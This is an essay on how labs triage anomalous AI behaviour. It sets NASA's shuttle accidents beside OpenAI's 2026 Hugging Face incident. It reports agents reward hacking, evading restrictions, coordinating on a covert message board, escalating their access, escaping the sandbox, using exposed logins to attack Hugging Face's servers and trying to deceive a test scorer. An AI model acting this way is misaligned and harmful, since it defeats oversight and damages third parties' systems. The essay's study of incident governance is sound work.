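# How compliance rules shape which odd AI behaviors get investigated

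## What happens after a model does something odd

Companies that train AI models often find anomalies, which are model behaviors that the developers did not intend or expect. For example, a model might cheat on a test, ignore an instruction, or leave a file in a place it had no reason to touch. Most anomalies do no harm, but a few have preceded serious trouble. The stakes are highest at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The term "frontier developer" comes from laws such as California's SB 53, passed in 2025.

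Staff can't study every anomaly closely, so they have to choose which ones to investigate. The filtering claim is that they first judge an anomaly by whether a law, a company policy or a reporting duty applies to it, that this habit determines which anomalies they investigate, and that they miss important ones as a result.

### Two invented examples

Suppose a developer trains a model to repair faulty programs and scores each repair by running twenty automatic tests. On one task, the model leaves the fault in place and edits the test file so that all twenty tests pass, which earns it full marks. This is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which a program learned to collect the same targets repeatedly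 instead of finishing the course. Most cases are still simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but OpenAI has seen them grow more complex as models improve.

Suppose another model is drawing charts from a table of figures in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. The sandbox has no internet connection, but the model can fetch software from a shared folder that hundreds of other sandboxes also use. One file it needs is missing, so the model leaves a short note in the shared folder naming the file, then finishes the charts without it. Nothing breaks, and no customer data is moved.

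Real anomalies are often about this size. *How we monitor internal coding agents* (2026), by a researcher at OpenAI, lists several: agents disguised commands by encoding them, called other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet.

### Four decisions

Someone has to notice the note in the shared folder, record it and investigate it before anyone can learn from it. Someone also has to decide whether to report it outside the company. Different people usually handle these steps, and a case can end at any of them.

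At the large labs, software detects most odd behavior. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several automated layers, from probes on a model's internal activity to an automated investigation, that run before a person responds. Anthropic wrote in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it also hears of strange behavior through users' thumbs-down clicks, emails and social media posts. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of the incidents. The human share may be smaller where a company closely monitors its own staff's use. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own. Either way, part of the decision about what to investigate is made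 months earlier, when someone chooses which workloads to monitor.

Suppose a researcher finds the note while reading transcripts. She can ignore it or record it, and her choice affects who else can know about it. Anthropic staff post such observations on the company's internal Slack, a messaging service. In late May 2026, one team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, but the leaders who handled a security incident in the same system on July 5 did not know the board existed.

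The next step is deciding how thoroughly to investigate. On-call security staff often get there first, and they may simply delete the note and block models from writing to the folder, which fixes the immediate effect. A root-cause investigation, which looks for why the behavior arose, takes far more work. According to The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says outside investigators would need, among other things, to run the models involved, reproduce the behavior, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. At Anthropic, researchers and other staff weigh a range of factors when deciding how much effort a case deserves. At OpenAI, moderate-severity alerts about coding agents have gone to two teams, one for safety oversight and one for security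 incidents.

Another group usually handles reporting outside the company. Policy and legal staff work out whether a law requires a report, executives approve what the company will say, and a board committee may review the result. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees those decisions. This process deals with safeguards, so an engineer with a puzzling transcript would rarely be involved in it. Large cases do reach the same bodies, which reviewed OpenAI's response after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic has also publicly disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems,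 as it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Outsiders can seldom tell who holds each of these powers. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, pieced together a generic frontier lab from published safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. They could name a human auditor, an incident response function and an executive safety officer. They found no named owner for incident reporting, nor for the authority to pause or restrict a model, and they add that owners may exist whom the companies have not disclosed. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the reviewers gave Amazon's framework 25% for its escalation procedures, on the strength of one sentence, and zero for an executive risk officer, because they found no mention of one. (Escalation means passing an observation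 to people with the authority to stop work or order an investigation.)

### What compliance framing is

Compliance framing means judging an anomaly first by whether a law, policy or reporting duty applies to it. For the note, a reviewer would ask whether anyone suffered harm, whether an intruder got in, and whether the model copied its own weights (the numbers that make it work) to an outside location. The answer to all three is no, so the reviewer could close the case in a minute without doing anything improper. A colleague who started by asking why the model wrote to a reader it had no reason to expect might keep the case open for a week.

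The compliance framing depends on the order in which people ask questions about an odd behavior, not on whether they obey the rules. A company can file every report the law requires while its researchers investigate oddities out of curiosity. A company can also think in compliance terms and still break the law.

Under compliance framing, a company may never find out what happened. This differs from secrecy, in which somebody knows a thing and hides it. OpenAI faced both suspicions in September 2026 over about 18,000 posts that its agents had written to a dormant German-language wiki. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known for weeks and kept the matter hidden. The other suspicion was that legal considerations had kept people from looking, but a spokesperson said that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident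 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Compliance framing is hardest to distinguish from ordinary triage, in which busy people rank cases by how much they seem to matter. Anthropic describes its own practice as this kind of ranking. It is more likely to staff an effort against a major observed problem, and less likely to investigate failures "that are rarer and have no clear path to a major negative incident." The note would probably get low priority under that standard too, even if no lawyers were involved.

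### The claim in four premises

The filtering claim breaks down into four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. More anomalies occur than staff can investigate.
2. Staff choose among them with categories drawn from legal and compliance duties.
3. Those categories decide what staff investigate, and not only what the company reports.
4. The categories pass over anomalies that warn of later harm.

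Investigators are short of time, but how short depends on whether investigating means reading a case or explaining it. OpenAI's monitor checked tens of millions of coding sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by staff. That is six or seven a day, few enough for a small team to read. Anthropic's monitors flag about 1% of the internal traffic they check. For one of its two monitors, a second automated stage discards 95% of the flags, and across both, researchers review around 50 sessions a week by hand. Explaining a case takes much longer than reading it. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers had six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message board entries, and they had to use an AI model for much of the reading (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's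 escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

The evidence for the use of legal categories comes mostly from company documents. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says employees should speak up about something that "feels off", which it explains as a possible breach of law, a possible breach of company policy, or a serious risk to health or safety. An employee who had seen the note could fairly decide that it was none of these. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* places triage, investigation and external reporting under "critical safety incident", a term that SB 53 defines. However, OpenAI wrote the framework to address specific regulatory obligations in California and the European Union, so its legal vocabulary is to be expected and is weak evidence of how engineers sort alerts in practice.

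The main question is whether such categories determine what labs investigate as well as what they report. Sidhu and colleagues argue that the definition of an AI incident affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate, but their example is public incident databases, which sit outside the labs. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows more directly that labels matter within a lab. The company handled the Hugging Face break-in under a traditional security playbook, and treated the wiki posts as misalignment (behavior at odds with what developers want) similar to cases it had already shared. Both are engineering labels, and neither comes from a statute. In its August 2026 technical report on the break-in, OpenAI conceded that the behavior of AI agents does not always fit traditional safety or security incident categories. Categories can therefore filter which behaviors get investigated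 without being set by law.

Sidhu and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, define incidents by harm that has already happened. These definitions exclude near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. California's definition covers some deception by models before any harm occurs. The note in the shared folder would fit none of the three definitions, but that does not make it a warning. The premise that warnings are being missed requires that some of the excluded anomalies pointed toward later harm in a way that someone could have seen at the time, and only past cases can settle that.

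### Rival explanations and the opposite view

An anomaly can go uninvestigated for reasons unrelated to compliance, most obviously when gaps in monitoring mean nobody sees it. OpenAI acknowledged that before the Hugging Face incident it had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than research workloads. Anthropic's main monitoring pipeline doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training that works by trial and reward. Other monitors cover that stage, but the company says they may not reliably catch rare incidents.

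Pressure to release is another possible explanation. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If that account is right, employees had recognized the danger, but executives put the release schedule first.

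Professional habit is harder to distinguish from compliance framing because both can produce the same evidence. Security engineers learn to find and fix vulnerabilities. An engineer who blocks the model from writing to the shared folder has done good work by professional standards, but may never ask what the model was doing there.

Sensible triage can also miss anomalies. Anthropic's monitors flagged two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the second automated stage did not pass them on to researchers. Anthropic says this was likely because that stage emphasizes high-risk pathways. A filter based on estimated danger dropped two real failures, so a missed anomaly is not by itself evidence that compliance rules shape what gets investigated. Stronger evidence would be a record of someone asking whether a rule applied and dropping the matter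 after hearing that none did, but companies have little reason to publish such a record.

The opposite view is that reporting duties cause more investigation. A company that must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days has to find out what happened, and it needs staff assigned to do so. The same law requires quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, and someone has to gather the material. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* fits this view, since the company published an incident response process to meet legal duties. But OpenAI describes its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of the new one and says some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires, so the duty may have made an existing process public without adding any investigation.

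How a new reporting duty affects anomalies outside the legal categories depends largely on whether it brings new staff. If it does, those anomalies get no less attention, and may get more because more people are reading transcripts. If the same few researchers do both jobs, time spent on a reportable event leaves them less time for other anomalies, such as one described in a note in a shared folder.

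## Anomaly, and how repeated anomalies come to seem normal

The note in the shared folder is odd only because its finder expected the model not to write there. If she had already read a hundred such notes, she would expect the next one and might scroll past it, even though nobody at the company ever intended the model to leave notes. A behavior is an anomaly only relative to an expectation, which staff can base on the design (what the system should do) or on the record (what it has done before). Whoever chooses between the two decides which behavior still counts as odd.

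NASA's space shuttle program twice came to judge anomalies by the record of past flights instead of by what the design allowed, and each time it lost a shuttle and seven astronauts. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia did so while returning to Earth in February 2003. The inquiries published enough internal paperwork for outsiders to trace the decisions flight by flight.

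### Mistake, artifact or discovery

Scientists face a similar choice when an experiment gives an odd result. They can attribute it to fraud or to a mistake, such as a mislabeled sample. They can call it an artifact, meaning that the instrument or method produced it. Or they can treat it as a discovery, which they then have to explain. People can disagree for a long time about which it is. According to WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result*, the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched two synthetic biologists spend months trying to convince reviewers that their main finding was a result.

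Scientists may stop objecting to an artifact once they know how to control it, or decide years later that one they had dismissed matters.

Calling an anomaly an artifact usually takes the least work, because only the method needs repair. An engineer might blame a poorly protected test for the case of the model that edited its test file to earn full marks, then lock the file and move on. One who suspects that training taught the model to cheat has to research how that happened. NASA and its contractor mostly chose the easier explanation for the seal damage that preceded the Challenger accident, blaming the putty around the seals and the way technicians tested them.

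### The damaged seals

The shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters, each built from stacked segments. At each joint, two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept the burning gas inside, and putty shielded the rings from the heat. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

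In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004) describes how two organizations got used to recurring damage on the space shuttle. For years, they repeated the same sequence of decisions. Inspectors found damage, and officials acknowledged it as a sign of danger. Engineers analyzed it, officials declared the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. When it returned safely, the accepted damage became the baseline for judging the next damage. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, the process by which a group comes to accept repeated warning signs as normal.

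The first sign of trouble came on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, when gas ate 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring. Nobody ever found deeper erosion on a primary ring in a joint between booster segments. NASA did not discuss the damage at the readiness review for the next flight, and the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, did not give it a number in its problem-tracking system.

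The full sequence started with flight 41-B in February 1984, after which inspectors found two eroded rings. Thiokol's engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, so the margin was about 5%. NASA's top-level review approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion."

In January 1985, flight 51-C launched with its joints at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas or heat damaged five rings, including a backup ring for the first time in flight. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made the damage more likely but that the condition was still acceptable. At the top-level review, a one-page chart justified the risk partly by citing the review held after 41-B, which had also accepted it.

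| Flight | Rings damaged | What NASA did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-2, November 1981 | 1 | Left the damage out of the next readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 2 | Accepted erosion up to a calculated limit |
| 51-C, January 1985 | 5 | Accepted the risk, citing the review after 41-B |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 3 | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 3 | Left the damage out of the next top-level review |

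Damage to the seals was unusual at first and then became routine. The commission's flight-by-flight table lists damaged or heated rings on 2 of the first 9 flights and on 12 of the next 15.

### A constraint that stopped nothing

The damage on flight 51-B should have broken the pattern. In June 1985, inspectors found that a primary ring in one of its nozzle joints had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and had never sealed, so only the backup ring had held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, a formal status for problems serious enough to justify not launching. He then waived it for every later flight. NASA's records show no matching constraint on the joints between booster segments, and one of those joints failed on Challenger.

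A 1980 Marshall letter allowed a constraint to end only once engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy described a looser test to the Presidential Commission. He asked whether the latest damage fell within what the program had already experienced, and whether the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. Under his test, each new case of damage makes the next one easier to accept, even though more damage would be a reason not to fly under the letter's test.

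Mulloy also explained the damage as an artifact of the leak test. Before launch, technicians checked the joints for leaks by pumping in air. At 100 pounds per square inch, putty could hide a ring that was not sealing, so they raised the pressure to 200. But the air also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas could reach the rings through them. The share of flights with damaged nozzle seals rose from 12% under the original test to 56% at 100 pounds and 88% at 200. Mulloy and engineers at Thiokol knew the test could cause damage but kept the higher pressure to be sure the rings sealed.

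The tracking system made matters worse. The commission criticized NASA for tracking only anomalies that were "outside the data base" of earlier flights. Under that rule, a problem could drop out of the system because it kept happening.

In December 1985, Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol wrote a memo with 17 reasons to close the erosion problem, although he belonged to a team still looking for a fix. When the commission asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, staff at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later testified that the entry was an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review. The shuttle launched five days after the problem was marked closed, with its joints at 31°F.

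Thiokol engineers had objected to the cold the night before. During that discussion, managers compared temperatures only for the flights with damaged seals, so they saw no pattern. The complete record for the joints between segments, which NASA and Thiokol already had, shows damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above.

### Why the people in charge did not step in

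In *System Effects*, Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's divisions and its reliance on other people's summaries hide the seriousness of a problem from those who oversee it, even when nobody conceals anything. After flight 51-C, for example, Mulloy took an 18-page analysis that listed cold as a concern to a mid-level review. The version that reached the top-level review was one page long and didn't mention temperature. Outside safety inspectors visited only occasionally, and they heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers had already defined it as serious.

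Vaughan's claim that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion goes too far. The chief of the astronaut office referred to "the secret seal," and NASA's former administrator told investigators that he had had no specific concerns about the joint. However, Thiokol and Marshall managers gave headquarters a detailed history of the damage in August 1985. Secrecy explains little about why the people at that briefing let the flights continue. They had the history and accepted a recommendation that it was safe to fly.

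### The foam and its labels

The shuttle's external fuel tank was covered in insulating foam. The original rule was that foam must not come off, because it could damage the shuttle, but it came off anyway. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), one wedge of foam, the left bipod ramp, is known to have shed pieces on seven flights, the seventh being Columbia's last. Those seven were about 10% of the flights with usable photographs.

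When NASA managers declared an In-Flight Anomaly, a specific part of the agency had to solve the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew. They declared one for each of the ramp foam losses of 1983, 1990 and 1992, with limited results. In 1983 they closed the case after workers repaired the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and no record shows that anyone dealt with the foam. In 1990 engineers poked small holes in the foam to let trapped gas escape, though they had not confirmed that gas was the cause. In 1992 two offices closed the same case for different reasons. One called the foam an accepted risk, and the other said it was not a safety issue. Nobody noticed the next two losses until the accident board had the old photographs searched.

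Then, in October 2002, foam from the ramp gouged a booster during a flight of the shuttle Atlantis. NASA's photo analysts recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly. Managers refused for the first time and instead assigned the tank's engineers an "action" to find the cause. The deadline slipped until after Columbia's planned return. Because an action did not have to come up at a readiness review, the documents for Columbia's review contain no discussion of the October loss.

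In this case the choice of label decided what people examined, much as the filtering claim would predict. The category came from NASA's own procedures rather than a law, but compliance framing covers internal policy too. But the earlier cases limit how much the label could have achieved. It required an answer before the next launch, and three times NASA accepted an answer that did not stop the foam from falling. The board also found that managers were anxious to keep to the International Space Station's construction schedule, so the schedule may have influenced their choice of label.

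### The pictures nobody took

On January 16, 2003, a piece of foam about two feet long broke off the tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit Columbia's left wing. It was moving at more than 400 miles per hour relative to the shuttle, according to a NASA case study (2011). The program formally classified the strike as "out of family," which triggered written procedures for an unfamiliar event. Yet after the accident, a senior NASA manager told reporters that the strike was not "out of family" with earlier ones, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Scrutiny on NASA Decision Process*.

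People could hold both views because "in family" had no fixed meaning. The Space Review's *All in the family*, by a member of the board's investigation staff, describes how the phrase sometimes meant that a result was within the predicted range and sometimes that it was outside the range but still acceptable. A young engineer who had learned the second meaning could tell a supervisor that a result was in family, and the supervisor might think it matched the predictions. People also used the phrase to end discussions in meetings.

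William Ocasio also examined the language of risk in the shuttle program in "The opacity of risk," a chapter of *Organization at the limit*, a collection of essays on the Columbia accident. Dombrowski argues in *Technical Language* that shuttle staff thought their technical terms were definite when, at crucial moments, the terms were vague.

Engineers worried about the strike wanted military satellites to photograph the wing while Columbia was in orbit, which could have shown whether the damage threatened the flight. NASA staff made three requests for images, and the board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now. Managers turned the engineers down. Vaughan explains in *NASA Revisited* that the managers had decided without adequate data that the strike was a "turnaround" issue, which meant tile repairs after landing, and not a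 "safety of flight" issue.

NASA had acted differently in 1988, when debris struck Atlantis and Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. Columbia did not carry an arm on its last flight, so pictures from outside the shuttle mattered more. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers did not act on the engineers' concerns because they believed foam could not hurt the shuttle and were under pressure to stay on schedule.

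### Incubation

Both problems lasted for years. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the booster joints, which designers had expected it to close, and the first known ramp loss came almost 20 years before Columbia's last flight. Barry Turner, whose research Vaughan draws on, studied the causes of 85 disasters. He called such a stretch an incubation period, when events that contradict people's beliefs about danger pile up and nobody explains or reacts to them.

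Vaughan points out that a long incubation period gives people many chances to intervene. It is much less useful as a warning, because people can tell that something was incubating only after the disaster. Every large engineering project has old, unexplained oddities in its files, and most never lead to an accident.

### When ignoring a sign is right

A group that stops reacting to a repeated sign of possible danger may be hiding the danger, normalizing it, or learning that the sign is harmless. People who hide a danger know about it, while people who normalize it believe they are safe. Normalization is therefore hard to tell from learning, because people who have correctly worked out that a sign is harmless also believe they are safe.

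Russell gave the Presidential Commission an ordinary example of a problem closed for sound reasons. Workers had found a loose bolt, so engineers changed the procedures and confirmed that the change worked. The calculated limit for O-ring damage was a good start, but engineers kept relying on the calculation after the damage had far exceeded that limit. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pressed Mulloy on this point, suggesting that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the other joints was suspect too. Mulloy answered that the low-pressure leak test explained the nozzle damage.

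Past success can also look like much better evidence than it is. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's, a NASA briefing noted that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights. But the briefing counted only three flights on which the ramp was known to have lost foam, and only those three were evidence of what such a loss could do. If one ramp loss in four destroyed a shuttle, three losses in a row would still end safely about 42% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area on the next flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the calculation a sleight of hand, partly because it left out several earlier losses.

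### Did the managers know?

The commission's members judged the Challenger decisions more harshly than Vaughan does. One of them, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the player bolder. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission concluded that managers had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous.

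Vaughan started from a similar view, choosing Challenger as an example of organizational misconduct. She changed her mind in the thirteenth month of her research, when she found that actions the commission had called rule violations complied with NASA's rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed record that a problem had received its extra review. Feynman had been shocked to see the phrase "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but Vaughan found it on charts for other shuttle parts too. She also found that the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the earlier charts that accepted the erosion. This was the hardest finding to reconcile with the idea of reckless managers and worried engineers.

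She attributes the commission's errors partly to hindsight. Its investigators knew which part had failed, so they collected the risk charts only for the boosters. Fifteen working engineers had joined the call the night before the launch. The commission heard from the seven who had opposed launching and from none of those in favor.

This is a strong objection to how the commission chose its evidence, but some documents from before the accident still count against Vaughan's reading. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the managers at that level apparently never learned of this one, so at least one important rule was broken. In July 1985, six months before the accident, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned in a memo of a catastrophe. Vaughan points out that "catastrophe" was a routine category at NASA, which applied to more than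 700 shuttle parts. But Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight, which the category didn't require him to say and hindsight can't explain. Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

The record best fits managers who knew the seals carried some risk, believed it was small, and had a launch schedule that made the belief convenient. That is less sinister than knowingly taking a large risk, but it is more than an innocent mistake, because people kept giving them reasons to check.

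Vaughan's method also has a hindsight problem, because she studied the boosters because they failed. The shuttle had about 60,000 parts and developed anomalies on every mission, so engineers must have accepted many that never hurt anyone. Without a count of those, no one can say how often normalization ends in disaster, or how much safer NASA would have been if it had investigated everything.

The Columbia findings are weaker evidence for Vaughan's theory because she helped write them. She worked for the accident board as a researcher and writer, and a NASA history volume (2006) credits her with most of the chapter comparing the two accidents. The board's account of the October 2002 decision is more reliable, since it rests on dated records of who recommended the label and what managers did instead.

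### Vaughan's idea in writing about AI

Writers on AI have begun to use the concept. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, discusses an essay by Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable when it is not. Companies let models take consequential actions, and because nothing usually goes wrong, they gradually become less careful or drop human review. Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. He says companies mistake the absence of a successful attack for proof of security.

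Willison's point about past success is sound, and the error he describes is the one NASA made with the foam. But he argues by analogy, without the evidence that makes Vaughan's case persuasive: a dated series of decisions in which the same people set a limit, saw something exceed it and accepted the result.

The analogy also changes Vaughan's idea. Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards, whereas Vaughan found that NASA's staff mostly followed their protocols and approved the danger in their reviews. Stricter enforcement can help a company whose staff skip reviews, but it will only produce more approvals if reviewers keep approving a growing problem.

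An AI company could test the idea on its own records by comparing how staff rated a behavior when they first saw it with how they rated the same behavior months later, and checking whether anything they learned in between justified a lower rating. The reported warnings to OpenAI's executives before the Hugging Face incident concern a real company's decisions, but they do not show that its standards became looser from one decision to the next.

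## Escalation, and the early warnings at OpenAI in 2026

In the seven weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, people at the company came across the models' odd behavior three times. An internal team saw it in late May, on-call staff traced it on June 27, and incident responders repaired the damage from it on July 5. Each time, the models soon carried on. OpenAI has since published a dated account of these events, so outsiders can trace how an AI company handled an anomaly, much as they can trace how NASA handled the O-rings. For OpenAI, however, they have only the company's version and none of its internal paperwork.

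Escalation means getting an observation to people who can act on it. It requires someone who sees the behavior, a category to file it under, a recipient whose job covers that category, and authority to stop the work. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had everything except the authority. At OpenAI, the category seems to have been the weakest part. Security teams know how to respond to an intruder, and infrastructure teams to a crashed server, but in May 2026 it was much less clear who should be told that one AI agent had left a message for another.

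### A real note in a shared folder

The invented note in the shared folder has a close counterpart in OpenAI's records. In most training and testing, OpenAI wants its agents to work alone in their sandboxes. To let them install software, it gave them access to Artifactory, its internal storage service for software packages. Many agents shared the same login.

On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It left a message in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and leaving their own. The shared login already let them write there, so they did not have to break in. OpenAI calls the result a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the public internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board.

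### Late May: a team sees the board

Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with instances of internet access that the experiment did not allow. In its two main accounts, OpenAI does not name the team, explain how the team classified the behavior, or mention whom the team told. It also describes no fix, and agents were still using the board a month later.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates the company's knowledge of the problem to this sighting, but a team can know about a problem without the company knowing in any practical sense.

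Someone trying to explain the sighting might have asked how many agents were writing to one another and whether training rewarded them for it. OpenAI doesn't mention anyone asking either question before the break-in.

### June 27: the test goes on

A month later, staff had more evidence. On June 26, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. The next day, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, which is a scan for open connections on other machines, inside the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and worked out that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

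Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff "determined" this. OpenAI's own word is "advised," which doesn't make clear who had the power to decide. Carlucci and colleagues found the same lack of clarity in their generic frontier lab.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons, but the nature of the test may have been one of them. ExploitGym measures whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software, so staff could explain the port sweep as part of the test. However, the test asked each agent to attack one assigned program by itself, not to explore OpenAI's network or help other agents. The hacking explanation also did not cover the message board.

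They also seem to have missed how much control the agents had. The agents kept their administrator access to Artifactory into July, and OpenAI first mentions responders finding evidence of that access on July 5.

### July 4 to 7: a good repair

Late on July 4, heavy traffic from the agents took Artifactory offline. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorized account and other signs of a takeover, and opened a security incident. They shut the service down, saved its contents and revoked the agents' logins. They then blocked the route to administrator access and built a fresh copy of the service. On July 6, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

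This was a fast and careful security repair, but it also erased the message board as a side effect. The leaders of incident response did not know the board existed, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. OpenAI does not suggest that anyone hid it from them, so this looks like structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense.

OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. A few minutes after midnight UTC on July 8, an agent reached the public internet again. By that afternoon, agents had found a different way to leave messages in the new Artifactory.

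The repair fixed the server but did not change the models. One of them, a research model that would do most of the later damage, had trained while the old board and the internet route were available. Investigators looking for a root cause would have asked what the models had learned from that access, and whether they would look for a new route once the old one closed. OpenAI does not describe anyone raising these questions before the tests resumed.

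### The break-in

The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR produced with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

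Many of the agents had been stuck from the start. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board.

The agents looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. They had read a public paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. Hugging Face hosts data from similar tests, so they went there for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check transcripts. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce passing answers, and they could have submitted them. OpenAI confirms that the attack did not improve their scores.

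On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

### How OpenAI found out

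Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On July 20 they found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the logins.

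OpenAI therefore discovered its role in one attack while investigating another. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway, because its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI.

OpenAI disclosed its involvement on July 21. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, apart from one little-used copy that staff found and shut down on July 29.

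### "Could" and "should"

OpenAI published a technical report and a blog post on August 26. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but in the blog post, it wrote that they "should have." In the blog post, OpenAI therefore conceded that staff ought to have responded earlier, not only that they had the opportunity.

OpenAI was also franker in the blog post, where it listed weak escalation of early warning signs among the causes of the incident. In the technical report, it said it was still reviewing how it responds to such warnings.

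The blog post deserves more weight, because companies seldom exaggerate their own faults. The difference in wording is poor evidence of what OpenAI's lawyers wanted. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to prefer "could," but OpenAI published both wordings on the same day.

### What had been rising during training

After the break-in, OpenAI's researchers reviewed the written reasoning and actions of models in past training runs. They found that agents in one run, which helped produce the research model, had increasingly probed their surroundings for tools and access they were not supposed to use.

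One agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the page had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine and used it to change the time. It then received a reward, which can make a model more likely to do similar things.

The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed roughly level during the run, so a simple count would have shown no trend, even though serious cases, such as agents passing data to one another, rose sharply.

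So a root-cause investigation would have had something to find, but one that began in late May might not have found it. The research models trained through May and June, so some of the evidence did not exist yet. OpenAI also improved its search methods later, once it knew which behavior to look for.

### What the outside investigators could examine

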